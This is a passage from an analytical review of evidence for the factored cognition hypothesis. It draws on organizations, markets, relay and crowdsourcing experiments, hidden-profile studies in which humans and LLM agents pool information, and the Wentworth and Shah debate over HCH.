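The PlanCraft results are weak evidence against the hypothesis in its unlimited form, because a tree with a larger budget wouldn't have to give each worker fewer steps. They are more relevant when the budget is limited, but even then serial depth doesn't explain the whole loss. To make one kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. In a team, the coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took only a moment to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary. A better coordinator would have noticed that the task was too short to divide.

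## Firms, bureaucracies and markets as evidence

Companies produce things that no employee could make alone or even fully understand, although managers also divide jobs that one person could finish sooner. Probably nobody at an aircraft manufacturer understands every part of an airliner. If divided thinking already works on this scale, the factored cognition hypothesis seems more plausible.

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists some ways a group can outperform an individual. A large accounting firm can complete more audits than one accountant, but this has little to do with the hypothesis because each audit is a separate job. Members of a group can also teach each other, which often takes less effort than having everyone work things out alone. Teaching is more relevant to the hypothesis, but it takes time that a worker in Ought's scheme doesn't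 have.

### Pins, files and tin

In 1776 the Scottish economist Adam Smith described a small factory where ten men made more than 48,000 pins a day. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, another cut it, and so on. Smith thought that untrained men working separately couldn't have made 20 pins a day each, so dividing the work made each man at least 240 times as productive.

Smith gave three reasons why dividing labor raises output. People get faster at a task they repeat, they lose no time switching between tasks, and somebody who does one thing all day may think of a machine to do it. All three depend on staying with the same task, whereas a worker in Ought's scheme leaves after 15 minutes. A trained AI model could make up for some of this, because it can practice a type of question during training and keep the skill without remembering any particular problem. But somebody still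 has to work out the steps, as somebody once did for making pins.

The German sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early 20th century, explained that large administrations work because officials have fixed duties, follow general rules and keep written files, so the work continues when one of them leaves. A file is the closest thing in an ordinary office to one of Ought's workspaces. A clerk who has never seen an application for a building permit can open the file, compare it with the rules and decide. But Weber's officials had years of training and made a career of the job, and he thought their power came partly from what they learned in office. Rules also can't cover every situation. John Wentworth compares managers to legislatures in this respect, and says the people below them have to use their own judgment much of the time.

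Markets need even less communication. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody could collect all the knowledge an economy uses, because much of it concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship. Prices make collecting it unnecessary. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it. They don't need to know whether the cause was a closed mine or a new use for tin.

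This is good evidence that a single number can sometimes replace a lot of explanation. But the manufacturer who reacts to the price has usually spent years learning her own business, and she knows which of her products could do without tin. A market lets people with a lot of local knowledge act without knowing what the others know, whereas the workers in a factored cognition tree have little knowledge of any part of the problem.

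A price also needs a product that buyers can specify. In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, Wentworth contrasts gasoline with intellectual work. A gasoline buyer only has to state the type, amount, place and time, while someone who hires an expert often can't tell good work from sloppy work. Getting most research questions answered is more like hiring an expert than buying gasoline.

### Why companies divide thinking badly

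Wentworth argued against the hypothesis in a deliberately one-sided 2022 post. He described it as an uncharitable rant and said his considered opinions were usually kinder. He called HCH an "infinite bureaucracy" and guessed that it seems plausible mainly to people who have never worked in a company with more than a dozen employees. He thought that anyone who has knows people are bad at splitting up cognitive problems, even though most bureaucrats are decent people who honestly try to help.

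One reader objected that groups obviously achieve things individuals can't. He said that start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator tend to sell for more if they have more employees. Wentworth replied that success leads companies to hire, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. More importantly, 100 people can put in 100 times as many hours as one person, so they can get more done in a month, but the hypothesis requires them to do so without anyone doing a large part of the thinking.

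Wentworth blames shortages of coordination and of good interfaces. *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* illustrates the first with a car dealership where the marketing department advertises particular cars and the salespeople don't know which, because the two groups don't sit together or talk much. Wentworth also notes that people whose main job is coordination, such as managers, entrepreneurs and real estate developers, tend to earn a lot, and that they earn more when they coordinate more people.

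High pay is only modest evidence, since entrepreneurs and developers also get paid for taking risks. And it isn't clear that a tree would have the same shortage of good coordinators. Copying one would solve the problem if they are expensive because few people have the talent, but not if the job is too much for any human brain.

#### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Existing staff have to take time from their own work to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to talk to. The number of pairs among n people is n(n − 1)/2, the same formula as for the parts of a design, so five people form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225.

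Suppose everyone on a team works 40 hours a week and each pair has to spend one of those hours talking to each other. On a team of n people, each person then has 40 − (n − 1) hours left for other work, and the team as a whole has n(41 − n). One person gets 40 hours of work done and 20 people get 420, but 40 people get only 40, the same as one person alone.

A tree avoids this by letting very few pairs of workers communicate. The 1,010,101 workers in the three-level tree form about 510 billion pairs, but only 1,010,100 of those pairs exchange messages. As a result, useful facts have to pass through more people. If two workers at the bottom of different main branches need the same fact, it has to pass through five other people, and each of them has to see why it matters. A tree also makes the training problem worse, because every worker in it is a newcomer.

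#### The designer, the lawyer and the army

Wentworth uses "interface" to mean anything that translates between how a system works and what somebody wants from it. He once overheard a designer ask an engineer to put one part of a web page at the top and leave everything else where it was. The engineer said this would push everything else down. They argued for about 30 minutes before it turned out that the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down. Two workers with 15 minutes each would have run out of time. If the request had arrived in writing, the engineer might have moved everything down, and the designer would have found out later.

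Wentworth's main example in the 2022 post is a business owner who needs a contract. She knows what she wants but not much law, and her lawyer doesn't know her business. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together. He says he has seen the same thing with product designers who could program and with customers who understood mortgages.

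For example, suppose a baker asks a lawyer to draft a contract to supply a hotel, and she closes for two weeks every January to service her ovens. She doesn't mention the closure because she doesn't know that contracts have penalties for missed deliveries, and the lawyer doesn't ask because he knows nothing about ovens. A standard checklist with the question "Are there times when you can't deliver?" would fix this. Lawyers do use such lists, which work for problems that other clients have had.

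Wentworth was answering a proposal by Ajeya Cotra, another alignment researcher, for experiments on whether people without expertise can get expert-level work out of an AI model that knows more than they do. He thought that centuries of experience with lawyers and their clients had already shown how hard this is. But he offers no measurements, and he sets a high standard for success. A baker still gets a better contract with a lawyer than without one. His argument is evidence against the claim that dividing the work loses nothing, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a divided system can be good enough.

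The US armed forces show what people do when an interface is missing. Wentworth says that when the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, the army and the marines had incompatible radios, so an officer who wanted to reach the other side of the island had to find a pay phone and go through a base in North Carolina. Three years later, the Goldwater-Nichols Act required officers to serve alongside other branches before they could be promoted to the highest ranks. Compatible radios would have solved the phone problem, but the Act addressed the wider problem of coordination between branches by having officers work with the other branches, which gave them more context.

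### The relay experiment

Between September and November 2018, programmers tried something much closer to factored cognition. Ought lists the experiment among its projects as Relay Programming. Ben Goldhaber, who led it, and Owain Evans describe it in *solving math problems by relay*. The first player received a puzzle from Project Euler, a website with mathematical programming problems, and had ten minutes to write notes and code. Then a new player took over both, and so on until somebody found the answer. A simple puzzle of this kind asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. (For 5 there are six ways, from 4 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.)

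In total, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

A participant told Wentworth that the experiment "sucked." The participant said people spent their turns catching up and repeated each other's work, and their progress mostly didn't accumulate. Eventually somebody, supposedly often the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched the official write-up.

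It matches only in part. Goldhaber and Evans describe a problem on which three players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. On another, 13 attempts brought the answer to within 0.00000001 of the correct value. The longest chain, with 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, did fail, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that no player found in their ten minutes.

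Another player said they sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and needed the full ten minutes just to read it. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. On one problem about primes, for example, the next step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which took ten minutes and didn't require understanding the rest.

Four solutions is also a less dismal result given how little time the relays had. Forty-eight hours is 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven turns (72 minutes) per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes, so many of the relays stopped before using as much time as a single person might have needed. They concluded that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay, but they made no rigorous comparison and thought that practice might help. Goldhaber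 later said that the trial hadn't been very informative about factored cognition, because the difficulty could have come from the problems, the teams or the software.

Rohin Shah predicted much of this before anyone played. The first puzzle suggested for the game was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes, and its proposer thought he would probably need about five hours to solve it. Shah expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long, or over 250 hours (1,500 turns), unless an expert who could solve it in ten minutes joined. For a 45-minute problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four and solve it alone.

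Shah and Wentworth both expected the relay to go badly, so the result can't do much to settle their disagreement. The relay's format also differed from a tree. Everyone could read all the notes, but only one person worked at a time, and nobody could hand a subquestion to someone else and wait for the reply.

### How a tree of copies would differ from an office

Shah and Wei Dai, a computer engineer long active in debates about AI alignment, thought Wentworth relied too heavily on existing institutions. They pointed to several differences that could make a tree work better than those institutions.

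**Shared aims.** Employees have their own aims, such as promotions, shorter hours and bigger departments. Shah instead imagines a tree of AI systems that just try to do the task, and he expects less office politics among identical copies even if they have human desires. Wentworth replied that most of these proposals train the AI to imitate people, so it would also pick up human habits, such as leaving out evidence against one's own answer. He had also worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had "no shortage" of coordination problems.

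In a tree, a talented manager costs no more than anyone else. Wentworth doubted that this would help much. He argued that if extra coordinators were so valuable, organizations would already spend a large part of their budgets on them. But he acknowledged that they might not, because managers do the hiring and may not want rivals for their influence. He gave the difference in cost some weight, especially since very good coordinators are extremely expensive.

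Shah argued that if 10,000 employees each need a 40-hour course to learn a new protocol for working together, the training takes 400,000 hours. With 10,000 copies of one model, developers only have to teach it once. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if it is what makes HCH better than a real bureaucracy, proposals should give it a much bigger role and researchers should test such protocols on people now. The translation of Bun gives Shah some support, because a guide that took about three hours to write could direct every agent. But the guide's author already knew what the agents had to do.

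Shah's tree of about 10³⁰ workers would be far larger than any government. Wentworth said that the problems of real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any idea by supposing that everything changes at some enormous size. Shah conceded that size helps only if each larger tree is at least slightly better than the smaller one. Reaching 10³⁰ workers takes 100 doublings, so a 1 percent improvement with each doubling would make the final tree 2.7 times as good, while a 1 percent decline would leave it about a third as good.

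Large organizations have to follow rules, imposed by governments and the public, that small teams can ignore. Shah thought a factored cognition tree would not face such rules. Someone suggested that safety requirements, such as making every step readable to an overseer, might have the same effect. Shah mostly disagreed, because he expected developers to consider the drawbacks of such requirements carefully.

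Both men also imagined the tree as made up of copies of themselves. Shah thought a group of copies would do much better than he would alone, provided they had time to get used to a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth thought a small team of copies would do far better than he does alone, but that they wouldn't use very many copies. He distrusted this picture because most people probably believe that an office full of themselves would run well, yet real offices are full of such people and don't always run well. So the two roughly agree about small teams with time to settle in. Workers who leave after 15 minutes don't have that time, though training could teach them the protocol in advance.

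#### What free labor can't buy

Another participant suggested that more than 99 percent of the effort in a tree could go toward avoiding mistakes. The person at the top could pass her question on unchanged to many teams, and other teams could criticize their work, much as scientists do. Wentworth objected that some judgments can't be delegated. If she can't tell real expertise from prestigious fakery in some field, she probably can't tell who else can, so asking more people doesn't solve the problem. He added that misunderstandings start as soon as she writes the question down. In software companies, programmers may build the wrong thing even if a boss explains the whole problem in detail.

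This objection is serious, but it overstates the problem in subjects where results are visible. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still compare the survival rates of different surgeons' patients. The objection is much stronger for new research, where nobody has a track record yet and the person at the top may not know what a good answer would look like.

### Conflicting interests or missing information

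Wei Dai's main argument came from the economics of the firm. As he reads it, nearly every theory of why economies are inefficient assumes that people want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large companies exist, since everyone could work as an independent contractor. If he is right, copies who share one goal would avoid most of the problems of real organizations.

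Wentworth studied the same field and drew a different conclusion. He thinks a major difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which people or decisions contributed to a result. Selfish people make this harder by claiming more credit than they deserve, but unselfish people also need to assign credit, because otherwise they don't know what to do more of. He therefore thinks prices would be useful even among people who share a goal.

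A member of a shared house said that during the Covid pandemic, the housemates spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeout food and walks with friends. They replaced the rules with a charge of $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of infection that someone took on, and the negotiations became much shorter. The price helped even though the housemates trusted each other to report honestly, because no one could easily judge how much a particular visit mattered to someone else.

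Wei Dai agreed that prices carry information, but said that selfishness adds a separate problem. Suppose a change to the schedule is worth $100 to one colleague and costs another $80. If both say so, they can agree on $90. If the second holds out for $110, the change may not happen, though both would have gained from it. Copies with a shared goal have no reason to bluff, and if finding the true costs takes a lot of work, a tree of copies has a nearly unlimited supply of workers. Wei Dai was skeptical about HCH for other reasons, but he didn't think Wentworth had explained why shared goals and nearly unlimited labor wouldn't be enough.

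Wentworth's start-ups are some evidence that they wouldn't be, though only from one man's experience. Hayek's argument also supports him, because the owner of the idle machine and the captain of the half-empty ship would have trouble finding each other even if neither were selfish. Wei Dai seems right about problems that more work can solve, such as measuring the cost of a schedule change. But more work doesn't always reveal who was responsible for a result. When a forecast based on 1,000 small judgments turns out wrong, there may be no way to tell which judgments caused the error, just as the debaters in the physics experiments couldn't find the false step in an argument they knew was wrong.

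### How persuasive errors can rise to the top

Wentworth also described how a tree of honest people could end up with a false but very persuasive answer. Suppose a worker near the bottom ignores her question and instead writes "The person at the top urgently needs to know this!" and gives an argument. If the worker above her finds the argument convincing, he passes the message on. The messages that readers most want to pass on get furthest, whether or not they are true.

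Some invented numbers show how strong this selection can be. The three-level tree has a million workers at the bottom. If one in 10,000 sends such an alarm, there are 100 alarms, and each needs two workers to pass it on before it reaches the person at the top. Suppose 99 of them are dull and have a 1 percent chance of getting past each worker, while one is gripping and has a 90 percent chance. Then the chance of reaching the top is

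0.01² = 0.0001 for each dull alarm and 0.9² = 0.81 for the gripping one.

An alarm that reaches the top of the tree is therefore almost certainly the gripping one. This can happen without anyone lying, and everyone who passed the alarm on may have believed it. A larger tree makes the problem worse, because the most gripping of 10,000 alarms is likely to be more gripping than the most gripping of 100. If workers also tend to leave out evidence against their own claims, the messages missing the most evidence may be passed on furthest.

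Selection isn't harmful if workers are better at recognizing true messages than at resisting false ones. One participant suggested giving workers a laboratory to test many of the claims they received. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a tree that could run experiments. He expected copies of himself to watch for this selection but wasn't confident that they would avoid it, and he was more pessimistic about most other people. Shah agreed that selection could become a major problem but didn't think real organizations provided good evidence that it alone makes teams useless.

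A stricter reply format would help too. A worker who may only reply with a number can't send an alarm, and the system that solved the Tower of Hanoi discarded answers in the wrong format. But the same rule would also stop a worker from reporting that the question was based on a mistake.

### Memory and conversation

Employees remember earlier work and talk to each other, like the two accountants who share an audit, so the success of companies is weak evidence about short, isolated tasks. Companies also choose what to work on. One reader suggested to Wentworth that big companies, by definition, work on problems that can be divided. Hiring more people doesn't pay if a problem splits badly, so the problems that large organizations solve are an unusually favorable sample for the hypothesis.

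Some of their failures are more informative. If two specialists who can talk for half an hour misunderstand each other, two strangers who exchange one written question will probably do worse. But failures that come from rivalry, high salaries or outside rules are weak evidence about a tree that has none of these. Most real failures have several causes at once, and neither Wentworth's examples nor the replies to them show how much each cause contributes.

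Call centers are closer than most offices to the setup the hypothesis describes. A customer who calls twice usually gets a different person the second time, who knows only what the first one typed. This works well for a lost password, because somebody has already written the procedure, but badly for an unusual problem that takes five calls to explain. Call centers usually handle such a problem by assigning it to one person until it is solved.

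## Research on distributed cognition and group intelligence

Nobody knows how well one person could have done the work of a whole company. Researchers who study small groups can get closer to that comparison, because they can give a group and an individual the same task and control what each member knows. Few of them set out to test factored cognition, so the relevance of their results depends on how closely the groups' work resembled a tree of short, isolated tasks.

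### Fixing a ship's position

*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) grew out of a day that Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist, spent on the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship in November 1980. Near land, the crew of such a ship has to mark its position on a chart every few minutes. On the ship whose procedure Hutchins describes, a team of up to ten people usually did this every three minutes:

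1. At a signal over the intercom, two bearing-takers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks that the team has chosen beforehand. They read off each landmark's bearing, which is its direction in degrees clockwise from north.
2. They report the bearings over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. The plotter uses a tool like a protractor to draw a line on the chart from each landmark. The ship is where the lines cross.

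Suppose the ship is 3 miles east and 5 miles north of the corner of the chart, but the crew doesn't know this. A lighthouse 3 miles east and 9 miles north of the corner has a bearing of 0 degrees, so the plotter draws a line due south from it. A water tower 8 miles east and 5 miles north has a bearing of 90 degrees, so he draws a line due west from it. These two lines cross at the ship's position. A church 7 miles east and 9 miles north has a bearing of 45 degrees, so its line should pass through the same point. If somebody writes 54 instead of 45, the line misses that point, and the three lines form a triangle whose shorter sides are about 1.1 and 1.5 miles long.

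No member of the crew works out the position alone. The bearing-takers don't need the chart, and the plotter can draw the lines without seeing the coast. Drawing them means nobody has to do trigonometry. The triangle the lines form also lets the plotter notice a mistake about a landmark he hasn't seen, such as a church.

The plotter can't tell from the triangle which bearing is wrong, so it helps if people know something about each other's jobs. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier paper by Hutchins, lists the role of overlapping knowledge among his influential observations. A plotter who has taken bearings himself knows how easy it is to swap two digits or sight the wrong tower, so he knows what to ask. Because the recorder repeats each number aloud, anyone within earshot can also object.

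Parts of this procedure closely resemble factored cognition. Each task takes seconds, and a bearing-taker has to pass on only a number of up to three digits. But the crew trained for the work and repeated it many times with the same colleagues, and navigators had developed the method long before. The procedure is therefore good evidence that people can carry out a decomposition somebody else has found. Hutchins later suggested, in *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation*, that such a team copes with disturbances partly because of how its members use their bodies. Workers who exchange only text can't use their bodies in this way.

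### Knowing who knows what

A group has transactive memory if its members know who knows what. In a couple, one partner may remember the birthdays and the other when the car needs a service, so each needs to remember only half the facts and whom to ask for the rest. The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the idea in the 1980s, and textbooks such as Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* list it as an advantage of groups.

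In Ought's idealized tree, all workers start out alike, so there are no specialists to know about. An index of earlier workers' findings would replace part of a group's transactive memory, but it wouldn't help a worker who doesn't realize there is something to look up.

People normally learn who knows what by working together, which takes time. But some groups of strangers can coordinate without that shared experience. *Flash Organizations*, by Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, cites film crews and disaster response teams, whose members coordinate through their roles. A boom operator knows what to expect from a grip even if they met that morning. Developers could similarly train AI workers for roles, as long as they know in advance which roles a problem requires.

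### Facts that nobody mentions

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a type of experiment called a hidden profile. Each group member gets some facts that everyone has and some that no one else has. The shared facts favor a wrong choice, and the right one becomes clear only when the members pool what they know.

Suppose a committee of three has to choose between Clara, who has six strengths, and Ben, who has three. Each member knows all of Ben's strengths but only two of Clara's, and no two members know the same strength of Clara's. Each member therefore prefers Ben, by three strengths to two, even though pooling what they know would show that Clara has more.

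A discussion may not put this right. Say that each member mentions each fact she knows with a probability of 0.2. One of Clara's strengths, which only one member knows, comes up with a probability of 0.2. One of Ben's, which any of the three could mention, comes up with a probability of

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49.

By the end, each member knows on average 2 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.8 of Clara's strengths and still knows all three of Ben's. Each member has also heard Ben's strengths more often.

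Groups of people tend to decide worse when the relevant facts are split among their members. In an experiment by Stasser and Titus that Collins describes in *Group decision making*, groups had to choose a student president. They picked the best candidate 83 percent of the time when every member had all the information, but rarely when the facts were divided so that each member's share favored someone else. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies from 25 years. According to *Consilience* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, it found that groups with divided information talked much more about shared facts than about unique ones, and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the information.

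Paying groups to choose well doesn't solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes told people exactly how much each characteristic was worth and paid them for choosing the best candidate, but the groups still found that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. People also tend to judge new facts in light of the choice they already prefer. Two experiments by other psychologists suggest that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if they exchanged every relevant fact.

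A tree of workers could do better than these committees, because the worker at the top can ask three others to list every strength they know of and give the lists to a fourth, who has never formed a preference. With nine facts, this takes a few minutes. So the experiments are mainly evidence against unstructured discussion. They would be stronger evidence against a tree if the workers had too many facts to list.

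### Hidden profiles for AI agents

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave similar problems to groups of AI agents. In one of them, four agents have to choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one fact that the others don't:

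- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The right choice is North Hill, which people can still reach by road. The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, but no single fact rules out either. This makes the problem harder than the committee's, where every fact was useful by itself. A tree could fail here if its questions are too narrow. If a worker asks each of the four "Can people use the bridge?", the one who knows the river level may well say yes, and the one who knows about the dam may not see why it matters. If she instead asks them for everything they know, she can combine the facts herself.

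On 65 such problems, groups from 15 models averaged 30.1 percent correct, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the problems. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 percent, while those who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4 percent. On the same three problems, discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent when it had all the facts.

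To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the problems:

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion, with another agent summarizing each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds in which each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
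| Every agent discloses all its facts before the discussion | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them, but they failed because they agreed with each other before the facts came out. More discussion didn't reliably help. On the three original problems, GPT-4.1 did better with 15 rounds of discussion than with five, but worse again with 20. Larger groups also tended to gain less from discussion. Groups of three agents improved by 35 percentage points and groups of seven by less than one point, though Li and colleagues had only five problems for groups of seven.

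This is one of the closest group experiments to factored cognition, because each agent has a small context and communicates only in writing. But the agents all talked to each other, and nobody told them that their information differed. A tree would avoid this particular mistake if its workers asked for complete lists. The exact figures may also depend on the choice of problems and models. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 problems, and Li and colleagues kept only those that it could solve with all the facts and usually got wrong without them. The models date from 2025, and their results varied widely. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 67.1 percent right after discussion.

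### Do groups have a general intelligence?

Some groups may be better than others at a wide range of tasks, much as some people are. In a 2010 experiment by the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues, reviewed in *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024), groups of three did five kinds of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in their scores. This factor correlated at 0.52 with their scores on a further, more complex task, but at only 0.15 with the members' average IQ and 0.19 with the highest IQ in the group. Groups scored higher when members shared speaking turns more equally and when they were better at recognizing emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

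Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined data from 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a general factor of collective intelligence that accounted for 44 percent of the variation in group performance. How the members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did.

These percentages sound more impressive than they are. In the combined studies, the average correlation between two tasks was only 0.27. If five tasks all correlate with each other at r, their main common component accounts for a share of

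(1 + 4r)/5

of the variation. That is 42 percent when r is 0.27, and it would be 20 percent if the tasks had nothing in common.

There are other reasons for doubt. Riedl and colleagues included only their own team's studies, and Rowe and colleagues say that most of the published studies left out reached different conclusions. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), a meta-analysis of eight independent samples, found that the factor correlated at only 0.26 with performance on further tasks, so it explained about 7 percent of the differences between groups. It also found that most studies had not controlled for the members' own intelligence. When Bates and Gupta controlled for it, average IQ explained about 80 percent of the differences in group scores.

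The number of factors is also in dispute. Rowe, Hattie and Munro's own experiment favored two, though it had only 29 groups. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalyzed the 22 studies and now find three related abilities (memory, attention and reasoning) within the general factor.

These experiments show little about trees of workers, whichever side is right, because the groups were small and their members talked to each other while they worked. If Bates and Gupta are right, the obvious way to improve a group is to find better members. Woolley and Riedl's findings, if correct, mean that how people work together matters a great deal, but some of what helped their groups, such as equal speaking turns, has no counterpart in a tree where workers exchange one question and one answer.

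### When a group beats its best member

A group can do better than its average member just by following its best one, so the more interesting case is a group that beats everyone in it. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, looked for this with a puzzle about assigning students to rooms. Each student benefits more from some rooms than others, and rules limit who can go where. They made the puzzle harder by adding students, rooms and rules. Groups of three who communicated by text chat were more efficient than even the most efficient individuals on the complex versions, but not on the simple ones.

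That result would be encouraging for divided thinking if it held generally, but Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, used the same kind of puzzle and found the opposite. Working in a group helped on the easy version and hurt on the hard one. The easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 possible assignments before the rules are applied. The hard version had eight students, six rooms and eight rules, which gives 6⁸, or about 1.7 million.

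Nederhand and colleagues planned for 152 participants but got 85, leaving only seven groups of three for each version. Their groups could also see and hear each other, which may have taken up attention that the hard puzzle needed. This small experiment makes it risky to conclude that groups gain an advantage as tasks become more complex, though it doesn't overturn the earlier one. AI teams, too, did much worse than single agents on the sequential tasks in Minecraft.

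In both experiments on room assignment, every member could see the whole puzzle. If three workers had each known only a few of the rules, one could have fixed a violation by moving a student, without knowing that the move broke another worker's rule.

### Strangers with a few minutes each

Crowd work comes closest to the hypothesis, because the workers are strangers who each do a small task and leave. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used a system called CrowdForge to test whether these workers could write an encyclopedia article about New York City. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, one worker wrote an outline with headings such as "History" and "Geography." Others each supplied one fact for a heading. Another group of workers turned the facts under each heading into a paragraph, and the system put the paragraphs in order.

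A group article took 36 small tasks on average and cost $3.26. The researchers paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Other crowd workers rated the five group articles 4.01 out of 5 on average, the eight individual ones 3.75, and the Simple English Wikipedia article on the city 3.95.

This is a success for small, separate tasks, but the comparison wasn't with one person who thought for a long time. Somebody paid $3.05 for an article has little reason to spend a day on it, and the articles written by one person were only about 60 percent as long as the group's. The topic also suits the method, since a paragraph on the city's history doesn't depend much on the one about its geography.

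The system had to tolerate a lot of bad work. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) cites an estimate that about 30 percent of what crowd workers produce is of low quality. At that rate, if all 36 tasks had to go well, only about one article in 380,000 would be good. The method works anyway because a writer with several facts can ignore a bad one. A bad outline is harder to ignore, and in one of the five articles it spoiled the later steps. In a separate test, the researchers partly remedied this by having workers combine the best parts of three outlines. Other workers preferred the combined outlines to the originals 61 percent of the time.

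The same group then tried a harder task, writing a news story about a scientific paper on how social influence affects which songs become popular. Two professional journalists helped split the job into 31 kinds of subtasks, and workers made 262 contributions for about $100. Some of the opening paragraphs impressed one of the journalists. But none of the openings or descriptions of the research mentioned an important finding, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The paper's author said many real reporters missed it too, so small contexts may not be the cause.

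#### When the plan has to change

In all these projects, the researchers chose the kinds of steps beforehand. Valentine and colleagues tried fixed sequences of tasks on more open-ended projects, with experts instead of casual workers. In their pilot, these teams "kept failing" because nobody could split the goals completely in advance. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) titled a later paper *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*.

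Valentine and colleagues therefore organized freelancers into temporary companies with roles, teams and a hierarchy, in which anyone could propose a change to the plan. Three outside leaders used this system for six weeks each to build an app for ambulance crews, a storytelling card game and a website for planning workshops. The 93 workers completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours, and expert reviewers found all three products acceptable. The three organizations changed their plans 566 times, or nearly once per task. After users tried the ambulance app, for instance, the team had to redesign it for the most serious injuries, which added 15 tasks.

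The project had no comparison group, so it shows that a flexible organization can do such work but not how much the flexibility contributed. The tasks also took longer than a workspace allows, with a median of about three hours.

The failure of fixed workflows is evidence against recipes written in advance, like those in Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer*. It is weaker evidence against a tree whose workers choose their own subquestions. But Valentine and colleagues also report that, in earlier research, crowd workers who had to make their own plans often lacked the context to change them sensibly, and the results were inconsistent or illogical.

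Hard thinking can be split into short, separate steps in some cases. In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, a crowd wrote short stories by repeatedly choosing a broad goal for the next revision and then splitting that goal into small tasks. These stories were better than those from a crowd that improved the text step by step. A short story is a favorable case, however, because a worker can read all of it before deciding what it needs.

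### What a strict tree forbids

The navigation crew and the Polymath participants followed each other's work, and this overlap helped them. A tree can reproduce some of it, since its workers share the same general education and several of them can do the same task. But a plotter also knows what the bearings are for and where the ship was three minutes ago, and a strict tree does not allow this kind of overlap.

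Factored cognition also forbids workers on different branches from talking to each other. The crew used an intercom, the freelancers had a shared chat, and company employees rely on conversation. But free communication has a mixed record. People and AI agents given hidden-profile tasks talked freely and still left out the facts that mattered. Losing free communication does little harm when the worker above knows whom to ask for everything and has time to read the replies, but it does more harm when someone she had no reason to ask has a useful fact.

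A worker in a tree can revise her own plan but not the work on another branch, and a worker below her can only suggest a change in his reply. In the three temporary companies, ordinary workers proposed 22 percent of the changes. Nearly all the rest came from leaders and team leads, many of whom had followed the project for weeks. A tree in which everyone leaves after 15 minutes has nobody who has followed the project that long.

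Sometimes 15 minutes would be enough for a worker to notice that the parts don't fit together. The makers of the card game hired 12 poets to write a short poem for each card, then hired another poet to rework the poems because they didn't share a tone. The 160 poems were about 15 words each, so somebody could read them all in ten minutes and notice the problem. If the poets had written 160 chapters instead, no worker in the tree could have read enough of them in 15 minutes to notice.
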